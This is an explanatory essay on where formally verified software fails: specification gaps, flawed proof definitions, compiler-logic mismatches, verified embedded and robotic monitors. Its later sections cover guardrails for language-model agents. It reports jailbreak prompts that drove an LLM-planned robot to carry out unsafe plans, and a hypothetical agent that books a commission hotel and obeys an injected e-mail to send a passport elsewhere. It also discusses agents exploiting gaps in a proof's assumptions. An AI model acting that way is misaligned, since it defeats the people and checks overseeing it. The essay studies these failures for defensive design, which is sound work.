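The two programs with loops are less convincing. To show that a loop ends, F* needs a quantity that gets smaller on each pass. If the developer doesn't supply one, hax supplies the constant 0, and F* would have to prove that 0 is less than 0. A strict checker should reject such a loop. F* did fail to verify both programs, but Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) attributes the failures to an unrelated limitation of the solver. The post says that projects handle such modules by admitting them. If so, the danger comes mostly from skipping the check, as it did with the false lemma.

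Kobeissi wrote all five programs as demonstrations, so they don't show that deployed code contains any of these errors. The mechanisms are in real use, though. Signal's ratchet code has two `assume!` lines, which state that the first call to libcrux succeeds and returns data of the expected lengths. Both assumptions look reasonable, but F* accepts them without proof.

Some gaps are easy to close. Symbolic Software says the default of 0 needs a one-line fix and notes that HACL* already defines rotation properly. Other gaps arise because hax reads the Rust program before the compiler has made some of its behaviour explicit, such as the code that runs when a value is discarded. Symbolic Software also credits hax with real verification of simple code. If a loop has a fixed range, F* checks each addition for overflow and rejects a function that breaks its stated guarantee.

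### A zero-knowledge proof that leaked its secret

In the four libcrux cases, the program was correct and the error was in the specification or proof. An earlier case was worse because the verified program itself was insecure.

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true, called the witness. For example, someone could prove they know the password behind a stored hash without showing the password. Such a protocol needs completeness (an honest prover succeeds), soundness (nobody can prove a false statement) and zero knowledge (the verifier doesn't learn the witness). In 2023 a team presented an implementation of one such protocol, Line-Point Zero-Knowledge, with machine-checked proofs of all three properties in the proof assistant EasyCrypt.

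Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, found that two of the three guarantees failed. They constructed an attack that makes an honest verifier accept a false statement, and they attribute this failure to a soundness proof that was done incorrectly. They showed that a verifier could recover the prover's witness, because the EasyCrypt model had inherited a deficient definition of zero knowledge for protocols of this type. They also found a gap in an earlier pen-and-paper proof that the EasyCrypt work had built on.

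A protocol can leak a secret despite a machine-checked proof that "the verifier learns nothing", because that phrase needs a formal definition and the definition can be flawed. In a hypothetical example, the definition considers only the first of two messages that the verifier receives. A protocol that sends random noise in the first message and the secret in the second would satisfy it, and the proof assistant would correctly accept the proof.

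Vitor Pereira co-wrote both the study and the 2023 work it finds fault with. The study recommends that reviewers read the models and assumptions of machine-checked proofs instead of relying on the checker's approval alone. This is difficult because a reviewer has to know both the cryptography and the proof language.

### One case is enough for possibility

A single well-documented case can establish that a kind of failure is possible. The zero-knowledge study shows that a machine-checked proof of soundness does not guarantee a sound protocol, however many other protocols are fine.

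These reports aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require knowing how many verified projects people have examined equally closely, including those where they found nothing and wrote no post. Nobody seems to have that number. libcrux was also not chosen at random, since the bug in its ARM routine had already drawn attention to it.

Even the split of nine and four is weak evidence of where bugs usually are. Kobeissi at first found bugs only in unverified code and turned to specifications after Bhargavan's remark about verified code. Without that remark, the count might well have been nine and zero.

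The figures for HACL* come closer to an error rate. Bhargavan reports two specification errors in nine years of use, for a library with 245,000 lines of verified F*, and more frequent bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. But these are only the errors that someone noticed, and Bhargavan is a developer of the library.

### Fuzzing a compression library that AI agents proved correct

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. lean-zip is a version of it for Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level. In simplified notation, it states:

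decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The agents' theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. By June 2026 the theorem had a more general form, presented in a Lean talk, in which the caller chooses the size limit.

This theorem would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Other proofs cover the compression format and checksums, and lean-zip passed a test suite. The theorem doesn't cover a file that `compress` didn't produce, such as one an attacker made by hand.

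In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes described using an AI agent, Claude, to attack the library. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. The fuzzers covered six entry points, such as unpacking a ZIP archive or decompressing a raw stream, and Claude added 48 hand-made files modelled on known zlib attacks.

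In 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory error in the verified code, but it found four inputs that crashed the program and revealed two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory and read files. As kirancodes points out, Csmith had found a similar pattern in CompCert.

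The runtime bug is an overflow in one addition. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n bytes for the contents and 24 for a header. It calculates the total in a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero after 2^64 − 1. A file can make the program ask for n = 2^64 − 1:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

So the runtime reserves 23 bytes, less than the header alone needs. It then reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from the file, so the rest of the file overwrites the memory beyond the array. An attacker who can overwrite memory can sometimes take over a program. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow, and so did a five-line Lean program that did not use lean-zip.

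The sum wraps around only for the 24 largest values of n. For n = 2^62 the sum is correct, and the runtime requests about 4.6 exabytes from the operating system. No computer has that much memory, so the program stops with an error, which is the second bug. The archive reader took the size from the file's header without checking it against the file's actual length, a check that the ordinary `unzip` program makes. This check would have prevented the crash and also stopped the archive reader from triggering the overflow, although other Lean programs could still have triggered it.

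lean-zip's proofs could not have revealed the overflow. Lean's kernel checks a program as a mathematical object and never needs to run it. To get something that runs, a separate compiler translates the program into C and links it with the runtime, as Dima (2025), in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq’s extraction pipeline*, explains. In the mathematical version an array has a length and some contents, and no step adds 24 to anything.

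The clean result for the verified code is good evidence for a narrower claim than the theorem, because the tools Claude used look for crashes and memory errors. They wouldn't catch a decompressor that returned the wrong text without crashing. Lean also protects ordinary programs from most memory errors, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about them, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system. So the test is better evidence about the effect of writing a decompressor in Lean instead of C than about the proofs.

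The number of runs doesn't bound the failure rate either, although it did for the random programs that Regehr ran through the repaired C compiler. AFL++, the main fuzzer here, produces new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so its runs are far from independent.

The account of the test also shows how easily people misplace the boundary between verified and unverified code. It describes the stripped-down program, including its archive handling, as "purely the verified code", but later states that the archive reader was never verified.

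### When compiled code and logic disagree

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a different sort of gap between Lean's logic and its compiled programs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 accepted as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The company's researchers found the bug while trying out the AI model GPT-5.6 for code review.

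Some Lean functions have both a logical definition, which proofs use, and a fast compiled version, which running programs use. The two are supposed to give the same results. The faulty function extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of the string, the logical version returned an empty string, which is sensible, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

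This matters for proofs because Lean lets them use compiled code. Some facts take so much calculation that checking them step by step in the kernel would be too slow. With a command called `native_decide`, the author of a proof can have Lean run the calculation as compiled code and add the answer as an axiom. The false proof used both routes:

1. Ordinary evaluation, which the kernel checks, proves that the piece is empty.
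2. `native_decide` runs the compiled function and adds an axiom that the piece is the whole text.
3. The empty text therefore equals a text that isn't empty, which is a contradiction.
4. Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as would its negation.

The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. An independent kernel can help against kernel bugs like those of July 2026, but it would not help here because it would accept the same axiom and reach the same conclusion.

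The command `#print axioms` does help, because it lists the axioms behind a theorem. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms. For the false proof, the command printed those three and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name, showing that the proof also depends on the compiler. Anyone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI system can refuse it if the list has a fourth entry. In libcrux, by contrast, a reader had to search through build files to find out which claims F* had accepted without proof.

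The list doesn't show whether the extra trust is misplaced. A valid proof that uses `native_decide` for a long calculation gets the same kind of entry as the false proof of Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the bug about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report.

The axiom list gives no warning when a verified program's compiled code behaves differently from its logical definition. Suppose somebody uses only the logical definition to prove a theorem about a Lean program that cuts up strings. The theorem would be true, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. But people run the compiled program, and in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 it could have returned the whole string where, according to the theorem, it should return an empty one.

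## Verified systems that act on the physical world

The Lean string bug arose because compiled code did not match the definitions used in proofs. A group at MIT tried to prevent this kind of mismatch in one small device by covering its program, compiler and processor in a single proof. The device switches a light bulb on and off when it receives commands over a network.

### From a network packet to a light bulb

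In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) modelled the application, device drivers, compiler and a RISC-V processor in Coq as a single system and proved it correct. They wanted to catch bugs that arise when developers of neighbouring layers make slightly different assumptions about the interface between them, as the seL4 and CompCert teams did about C. If developers have to prove both layers against the same description of the interface, a disagreement makes one of the proofs fail.

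The theorem is about the device's input-output trace, the list of everything the processor reads from or writes to other devices. Fetching a packet from the Ethernet card adds reads to the trace, and switching the bulb adds a write. Let Q be the specification of acceptable behaviour, including the trace, and let p ⇓ Q mean that program p satisfies Q whatever happens at the points where its behaviour is left open. The proof joins three results:

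1. The source program satisfies its specification: p ⇓ Q.
2. The compiler C preserves specifications: for every p and Q, if p ⇓ Q then C(p) ⇓ Q.
3. The processor produces only traces that the RISC-V instruction set allows for the compiled program.

Together, these results imply that the source program allows the processor's trace. The second and third results both depend on a formal description of RISC-V, but the combined theorem doesn't mention it. Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues point out in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) that an auditor therefore doesn't need to check whether the compiler and the processor interpret RISC-V the same way.

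Even a wrong description of the instruction set could do no harm here. If it swapped the instructions for addition and subtraction, the compiler would emit "subtract" wherever the program adds, and the processor would respond by adding. The bulb would still work, although the same compiled program would fail on an off-the-shelf chip.

The MIT group used a simplified RISC-V without virtual memory or exceptions. Any instruction in it that needs either feature counts as a failure, and the compiler proof shows that compiled programs never fail this way.

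The group also had some evidence that its version of RISC-V matched everyone else's. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the group first built the controller from a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled with GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with the versions from Coq. The Coq hardware worked with the GCC-compiled code, and the Coq software worked on the commercial chip. If the group's version of RISC-V had swapped addition and subtraction, the verified software would have failed on that chip. The test covered only the instructions and situations that a light-bulb controller needs.

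### Where the light-bulb proof stops

When the program reads from a device, the model allows the device to return any value. To prove that a property holds after reading address a, the developers had to prove:

a is a device address, and for every value v, the property holds once "read v from a" is in the trace.

The proof therefore still covers the software when an Ethernet card returns nonsense. But the theorem relates the write that switches the bulb only to the bytes that the processor read. To conclude that somebody sent the command, one must also assume that the card passed on what arrived over the cable.

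On the output side, the theorem covers the system only up to the write that should turn on the bulb. If the bulb has burnt out or a wire has come loose, the bulb won't light even though the theorem still holds.

The processor in the proof is a design written in Kami, a hardware language embedded in Coq. Other tools turn that design into a working circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a file. An error in those tools, an unstable power supply or a flipped bit could make the circuit behave differently from the design. The proof removes the need to trust the compiler and the processor design, which is more than seL4's binary validation does, but it covers a far simpler system than seL4.

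### A cryptographic garage-door opener

*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) describes a verified server that flips one bit of state when it receives a properly authenticated message, which is enough to control a garage door. The proof covers all the software installed on the device.

The group wrote and verified the parts in different ways. Some libraries are mathematical functions, others are C-like programs, and some are machine code. The final theorem refers only to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, on which the authentication relies. To understand what the server does, a reader can therefore ignore the source languages and verification tools, and needs to trust only Coq's kernel and the description of the machine language.

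The theorem also sets a fixed limit on memory use, which CompCert's theorem and Verdi's proof do not. A stack overflow like the one that crashed Verdi's leader would violate it.

In a thesis on this work, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen describes the server's machine code as proved to "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate". This means that, from any point in a run, the server will later reach a point where its trace satisfies the predicate. A server that hung halfway through a packet and never recovered would violate this requirement.

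The bit can still differ from the door's actual position. If the door jams while opening, the server may record it as open when it is half closed, and the next valid command will then do something the owner doesn't expect. Preventing this would require a sensor on the door and a specification that includes the door's position.

### Keeping the key secret

A thief who learns the secret key can send a valid message, and the server will open the door, as its specification requires. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) extends the same compiler's proof to cover timing leaks.

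They don't measure time. Instead, the model keeps a list of everything an attacker might learn from a run. An addition reveals nothing about its inputs, a memory access reveals its address, and a branch reveals which way it went. A program passes if this list depends only on public information. For a program that reads a username u and a passphrase s, they require:

There is a function f such that, for every u and s, the leaked list is f(u).

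The order of the words matters. If the requirement were that for every s there is such a function, f could be different for each passphrase, and a program that leaked the passphrase would pass.

The definition is harder to get right when the compiler may make choices of its own, such as where to put a temporary variable. Requiring that the leaks depend only on those choices and on public information is not enough, as Conoly and colleagues show with a program that takes a secret number x and creates a temporary variable x times. The compiler makes x choices, so anyone who can see the list of choices can count them and find x. The program meets the requirement but still leaks the secret. Like the deficient definition in the zero-knowledge case, this requirement would have let a proof assistant approve a leaky program.

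Conoly and colleagues left the processor proofs for later work, so their theorems go only as far down as machine code. They also note that this discipline doesn't stop attacks such as Spectre.

| System | Lowest layer in the proof | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, 2021 | Processor design | Manufacture of the circuit, Ethernet card, wiring |
| Garage-door opener, 2024 | Machine code | Processor, network hardware, the door |
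| Timing proofs, 2025 | Machine code | Processor's real timing, instructions run ahead of time |

### Faults in hardware descriptions

A proof that ends at machine code needs an accurate description of the processor, because a mistake in that description no longer cancels out. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a much larger proof of this kind, done with AI agents. The proof covers xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, running on several processor cores. One of its theorems states that, under stated conditions, if a user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce on the screen is `hello world`.

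The work took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found a bug in RISC-V's official formal description, which is written in a language called Sail, and another in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. These two are more worrying for other projects, because a team that trusted the description could have proved something false about real chips. The xv6 proof exposed them because it applied the description to a large program.

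Devices other than the processor usually have no formal description. Engineers work from datasheets, which are often wrong or incomplete, according to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026). The speakers' group derives a description of each device from its Verilog, the code that defines its circuits, and proves that the description matches the code. Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues first did this for an I2C controller, which lets a processor exchange data with simple chips such as temperature sensors.

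This method needs the device's design, and the group works with an open-source chip. For the incubator, it could help show that the software receives the number the sensor sent, whether or not that number is right.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof about motion

A light goes out when the current stops, but a car keeps moving after the brakes go on, so a proof that it avoids a collision needs equations of motion. Those equations simplify the real car. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks during operation whether the car still behaves as the equations predict. It works in five steps:

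1. An engineer writes a model that alternates between two parts. A controller chooses a command, and then the car moves according to differential equations for at most T seconds.
2. The engineer proves that the model stays safe however often the two parts repeat. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can reason about programs and differential equations together.
3. ModelPlex takes the values before and after a step and asks whether the model could have produced that step. It turns this question into a formula containing only arithmetic, with a proof that the formula is right.
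4. While the car is running, a small program called a monitor evaluates the formula. It checks each proposed command before the car carries it out, and then compares the next sensor readings with the motion that the model allows.
5. If either check fails, a fallback such as full braking takes over.

The safety proof depends only on the commands the monitor lets through, not on how the controller computes them. The controller may therefore be a neural network that nobody can verify.

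### A car, an obstacle and a wrong number

Consider a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Every T seconds, its controller may either keep the speed or brake with deceleration B. If it keeps the speed, the car travels a distance of vT before the next decision. Braking to a stop takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2B). Keeping the speed is therefore safe if

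d ≥ vT + v²/(2B).

The command monitor always accepts "brake". It accepts "keep speed" when the car could hold its speed until the next decision and still stop before the obstacle. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), decisions are half a second apart, and the engineer has assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s². The car travels 10 metres before the next decision and needs another 25 to brake, 35 in total. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the monitor accepts "keep speed".

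But the road is wet, and the brakes manage only 5 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s now takes 40 metres instead of 25.

| Time | Command | Model's prediction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Keep speed | 20 m/s, 40 m left | 20 m/s, 40 m left |
| 0.5 s | Brake | 20 m/s, 30 m left | 20 m/s, 30 m left |
| 1 s | Brake | 16 m/s, 21 m left | 17.5 m/s, 20.6 m left |
| End | | Stops with 5 m left | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |

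The command at time zero made the collision unavoidable. If the car had braked immediately, it would have stopped just as it reached the obstacle. Half a second later, it had 30 metres left and needed 40 to stop.

The monitor detects the mismatch after one second, when the speed is 17.5 m/s instead of 16. It can't detect it earlier by comparing motion, because a car that isn't braking moves the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. Every reading matches the model until the first half-second of braking is over. The proof and the monitor's arithmetic are correct, and the only mistake is the value of B.

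The engineer could set B to 5, and the car would then need 50 metres of clear road ahead to keep its speed. On a dry road it would start braking 15 metres earlier than necessary. On ice, deceleration might be perhaps 1 m/s², and allowing for that would raise the distance to 210 metres, making the car nearly useless in a city. The car could tap its brakes now and then to give the monitor an earlier measurement, but only of the road it has already passed over.

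### Errors in the sensors

A wrong distance reading can be even harder to detect. Suppose the road is dry and the car really can brake at 8 m/s², but the sensor always adds three metres. It reports 36 metres when the obstacle is 33 metres away, so the monitor accepts "keep speed". Half a second later, the sensor reports 26 metres when the true distance is 23. The reading has fallen by the 10 metres the model predicts, so the monitor detects no error. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s.

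If the engineer knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than three metres, the monitor can subtract three metres from every reading. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer used a version of this in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013) to prove that a robot stays safe even when its position measurements and motor control are only approximate. The proof requires limits on those errors, and the limits have to come from measurements or the manufacturer.

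Exact comparisons are also useless with real sensors. A monitor that required a speed of exactly 16 m/s would raise an alarm at 15.99. The model therefore has to allow a range of motions. A wide range avoids false alarms but may hide a real change in the brakes.

### VeriPhy and its robots

ModelPlex gives an engineer a formula about real numbers, which a computer can't store exactly. If rounding turned 34.9999 into 35, the monitor could accept a command that the proof forbids. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that carries the safety proof from the model down to machine code:

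1. KeYmaera X, a prover for differential dynamic logic, checks the safety proof, and ModelPlex derives the monitors.
2. The tools build a sandbox, a program that passes on the untrusted controller's command if the monitor accepts it and otherwise uses the fallback.
3. They replace each real number with an interval that is guaranteed to contain it. The sandbox treats a condition as true only if it holds for the whole interval, so rounding can cause an unnecessary stop but not an unsafe command.
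4. CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, translates the sandbox into machine code.

The proofs use the provers KeYmaera X, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues also checked KeYmaera X's reasoning in Isabelle/HOL, so that users don't have to trust KeYmaera X alone. They still have to trust that a statement keeps its meaning when it moves from one prover to another.

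They tested the result on an ordinary commercial robot. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer and colleagues used the same tools for robots that follow curved paths between chosen points, with limits on their speed. The robot could use an untrusted controller and an untrusted route planner. In the experiments, the model's physical assumptions mostly held, but controllers that stayed within the model more reliably also drove less efficiently.

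These experiments are good evidence that one can build such a system and that its monitors don't constantly stop the robot. They are weaker evidence about safety on public roads, since a small robot in a known setting has few chances to encounter anything the model omits. The sandbox's theorem also assumes that the sensor readings are correct, so the proof doesn't account for obstacles the sensor can't detect.

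### When the fallback is dangerous

Rejecting a command is safe only if the fallback is safe. In the car example, the monitor accepts "keep speed" only if the car will still be able to stop afterwards, so under the model, braking always works when the monitor falls back to it.

If the monitor finds that the motion itself doesn't match the model, this reasoning no longer applies, because the proof that braking is safe used the same model. After one second on the wet road, the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the deviation from the model is bounded. In the example, this could mean that the brakes always manage at least 5 m/s², but an engineer who knew that would have used 5 in the model from the start.

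A fallback can also behave as modelled and still be dangerous, because the model leaves something out. A car that stops avoids hitting what is in front of it, but it may be on a railway crossing or have a lorry close behind. The 2013 paper on obstacle avoidance addresses part of this problem by distinguishing passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving, from a stronger property that also leaves other moving things enough room to avoid the robot. A robot that stops directly in front of a cyclist may satisfy the first and violate the second.

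Some systems have no command that is safe for long. An airplane, for example, can't stop in the air. The monitor in an infant incubator could switch the heater off whenever the sensor readings look wrong, which would prevent overheating, but the infant would slowly get cold. The best fallback is probably an alarm that calls a nurse, and the infant's safety then depends on how quickly someone comes.

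### Checking a language model's actions

Researchers have started to put similar checks between language models and the tools or robots the models control. These checks usually rely on rules about named objects and actions rather than equations of motion.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. An operator writes general rules in English, such as "do not block emergency exits". A separate language model combines the rules with the robot's map of its surroundings and translates them into formulas in temporal logic, which can express what must always or never happen. For a building with an exit called door 3, the result might be "never park at door 3". A conventional algorithm then compares the plan with these formulas and changes the plan if it conflicts with them.

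"Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots" tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, using prompts designed to make the planning model ignore its safety training. Without RoboGuard, the robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans. With RoboGuard, it carried out less than 2.5% of them and could still carry out safe plans.

If the algorithm in the last step works as intended, any plan that passes obeys every formula. But a language model wrote the formulas, and the robot's perception supplied the map. If the map shows door 3 as an ordinary door, there will be no formula about it, and the checker may approve a plan that parks the robot in front of an emergency exit. The 2.5% figure covers only the attacks the researchers tried, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

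AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, lets people write the rules directly. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For instance, when an agent is about to delete a file, a rule could require the user's approval if the file is outside the project folder. In tests, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. The checks took milliseconds.

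AgentSpec checks conditions but doesn't prove that its rules are enough to ensure safety. OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote rules for the household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but they flagged only 71% of the hazardous actions. The missed actions broke none of o1's rules, so a more reliable checker would have missed them too.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich and colleagues, 2025) adds a program verifier. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the user's safety requirements into a formal specification and writes a short program to enforce it. The system tests this program and tries to prove that it meets the specification, and the language model revises it if the proof fails. The program then checks each action before the agent takes it. Most of the computationally intensive reasoning therefore happens before the agent starts work.

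VeriGuard's proof covers the enforcing program, so it can reveal a mistake in that program's logic but not in the specification. Suppose a user says an agent must not send patient records outside the hospital, but the specification only forbids e-mail to outside addresses. The program may enforce the specification perfectly while the agent uploads the records to a public website.

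## What the record predicts for agents whose actions must be proved safe

VeriGuard and RoboGuard check actions against rules that a language model helped to write. A stricter design requires a machine-checked proof for every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a formal contract and a program called the Airlock enforces it. The agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock's tools, and each tool call must come with a Lean proof that the contract's clauses hold throughout the call.

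In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. That hotel has no rating yet, so the statement the agent has to prove is false, and the Airlock rejects the call. Later the agent receives an e-mail with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can block both calls without detecting the commission or the trick, because neither call has a valid proof.

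### From verified software to verified actions

The argument from software to such agents has five steps:

1. People have found very few failures in the parts of verified software that a proof covers.
2. They have found most failures in specifications, interfaces, tools and hardware models.
3. A verifier-gated agent has the same structure, with proofs that depend on assumptions.
4. Its failures should therefore also come from false assumptions.
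5. Engineers can find and repair those assumptions, so such agents should become steadily safer.

Steps 1 and 2 fit the record well, although it covers only a few systems and specialists built most of them.

Step 3 is only partly right. seL4's developers wanted their theorem to be true and spent years on it. An agent produces a new proof for each action, perhaps thousands a day, and may have an interest in getting a particular action accepted.

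Step 4 follows because every proof is conditional on its assumptions. This is true whether the agent is designed well or badly, so we can infer from step 4 where failures will occur but not how many there will be.

Most of the doubt is about step 5. The developers of seL4 and CompCert could work through their assumptions one at a time because the assumptions were few and changed slowly. An agent acting in the outside world may depend on many assumptions that keep changing, and it may benefit when one of them is false.

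### The five classes of assumption again

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their contracts protect the real world if six assumptions hold. None of the six concerns the agent, so the theorem covers a malicious agent as well as a careful one. The assumptions fall into the same classes as those behind a verified compiler.

| Class | For a compiler | For an agent | Compared with a compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
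| Specification | Compiled code must behave like its source | The clauses capture what people want protected | Much harder to state, and testing it takes human judgement |
| Model of the source language | The formal account of C matches real C | The formal account of each tool covers everything the tool can do | Less to describe, but the service behind a tool can change without notice |
| Tools | Proof checker, assembler and linker work | Proof checker and the program around it work | As easy to test, but someone may be trying to fool them |
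| Model of the machine | The processor follows its manual | Processor, sensors and motors behave as modelled | Similar for purely digital agents, harder for robots |
| Environment | Other people's code follows the calling conventions | People, companies and other agents behave as modelled | Much harder |

Two of the six assumptions connect the Airlock's records to the world. Fidelity means that the records stay a correct description of the world. Adequacy means that the clauses are enough:

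If ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

Here ρ(w, s) means the record s correctly describes the world w, C(s) means s satisfies the clauses, and Safe(w) means w is as the parties want it.

Suppose a hotel collects a 60-euro tourist tax at the desk and the booking tool never records it. With 1,980 euros on record, the agent can prove that the trip is within budget, even though the family pays 2,040 and exceeds it. This is a failure of fidelity. If the hotel is next to a building site, the family may be unable to sleep even though every record is correct, which is a failure of adequacy.

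Adequacy can sometimes be proved separately. If the recorded amount is never less than the amount actually spent, and the clause keeps the recorded amount within the budget, then actual spending is within the budget. But no proof can show that staying within budget was what the family cared about.

Designs that sound alike can also check different things. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check whether the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules can all be true together. If they can, the action may proceed. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 1,990 euros from a budget of 2,000, and the formula allows a fee anywhere between 0 and 20 euros. The solver can choose a fee of 5 euros and find no conflict, so the payment may proceed. The Airlock would require a proof that covers every possible fee, and no such proof exists because a fee above 10 euros would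 exceed the budget.

### The hopeful case

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. In their proposal, an AI may write a program and its proof, but not the proof checker. One checker they cite is only 300 lines long. No system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. They name seL4 as an example of what people have verified by hand, and they expect AI to do such work quickly.

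For software, that expectation has largely come true. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI's success rate at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the code as well, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In 2026, AI agents produced proofs for a compression library and a small operating system. The effort of writing proofs kept verification rare for decades, but it is no longer the main obstacle.

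The software record supports much of the rest. Failures were concentrated in a few small places that engineers could identify, the proved parts were reliable, and the proofs expanded over time to cover more of the system. A gate is also software, so the same should apply to it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a more ambitious argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description. For anything else, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. The incubator routine had no proof until the engineer assumed that `low` was no greater than `high`, but it would have worked in a hospital where nobody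 ever swapped the limits.

The argument also counts against requiring that actions be proved safe, because an adversary who finds every unproved gap will look for gaps in the proof's assumptions too. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept this, since their list of unsolved problems includes provably secure hardware and sensors.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers a more flexible version with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee of safety. The paper also provides a scale for grading each component. On its 0-to-7 scale for specifications, the travel contract's budget clause would be at about level 3, a handwritten rule for a limited property. The hotel clause would be nearer level 2, because it relies on an AI model that nobody can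 inspect to determine what counts as a good hotel.

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% over 1,000 steps and 37% over a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The history of seL4 supports this, because the engineers could tell what to repair from a written assumption about device memory.

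They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong, while an attacker only needs one that is good enough for a single plan to work, and can correct it along the way.

### The sceptical case and the replies

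Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not physical systems. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover used a verification tool to check the lander's software for internal bugs, but had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and notes that about half of all missions have failed. Perfect verification would therefore have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

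Dickson adds that the harms people fear most from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail. Predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating a whole body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Nobody has the data to start a whole-body simulation either, and Dickson expects AI to solve these modelling problems only when it is already too powerful for the solution to help.

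Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be inexact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. To ensure that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it into a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, much as assuming a car's brakes are weak makes it stop earlier than necessary.

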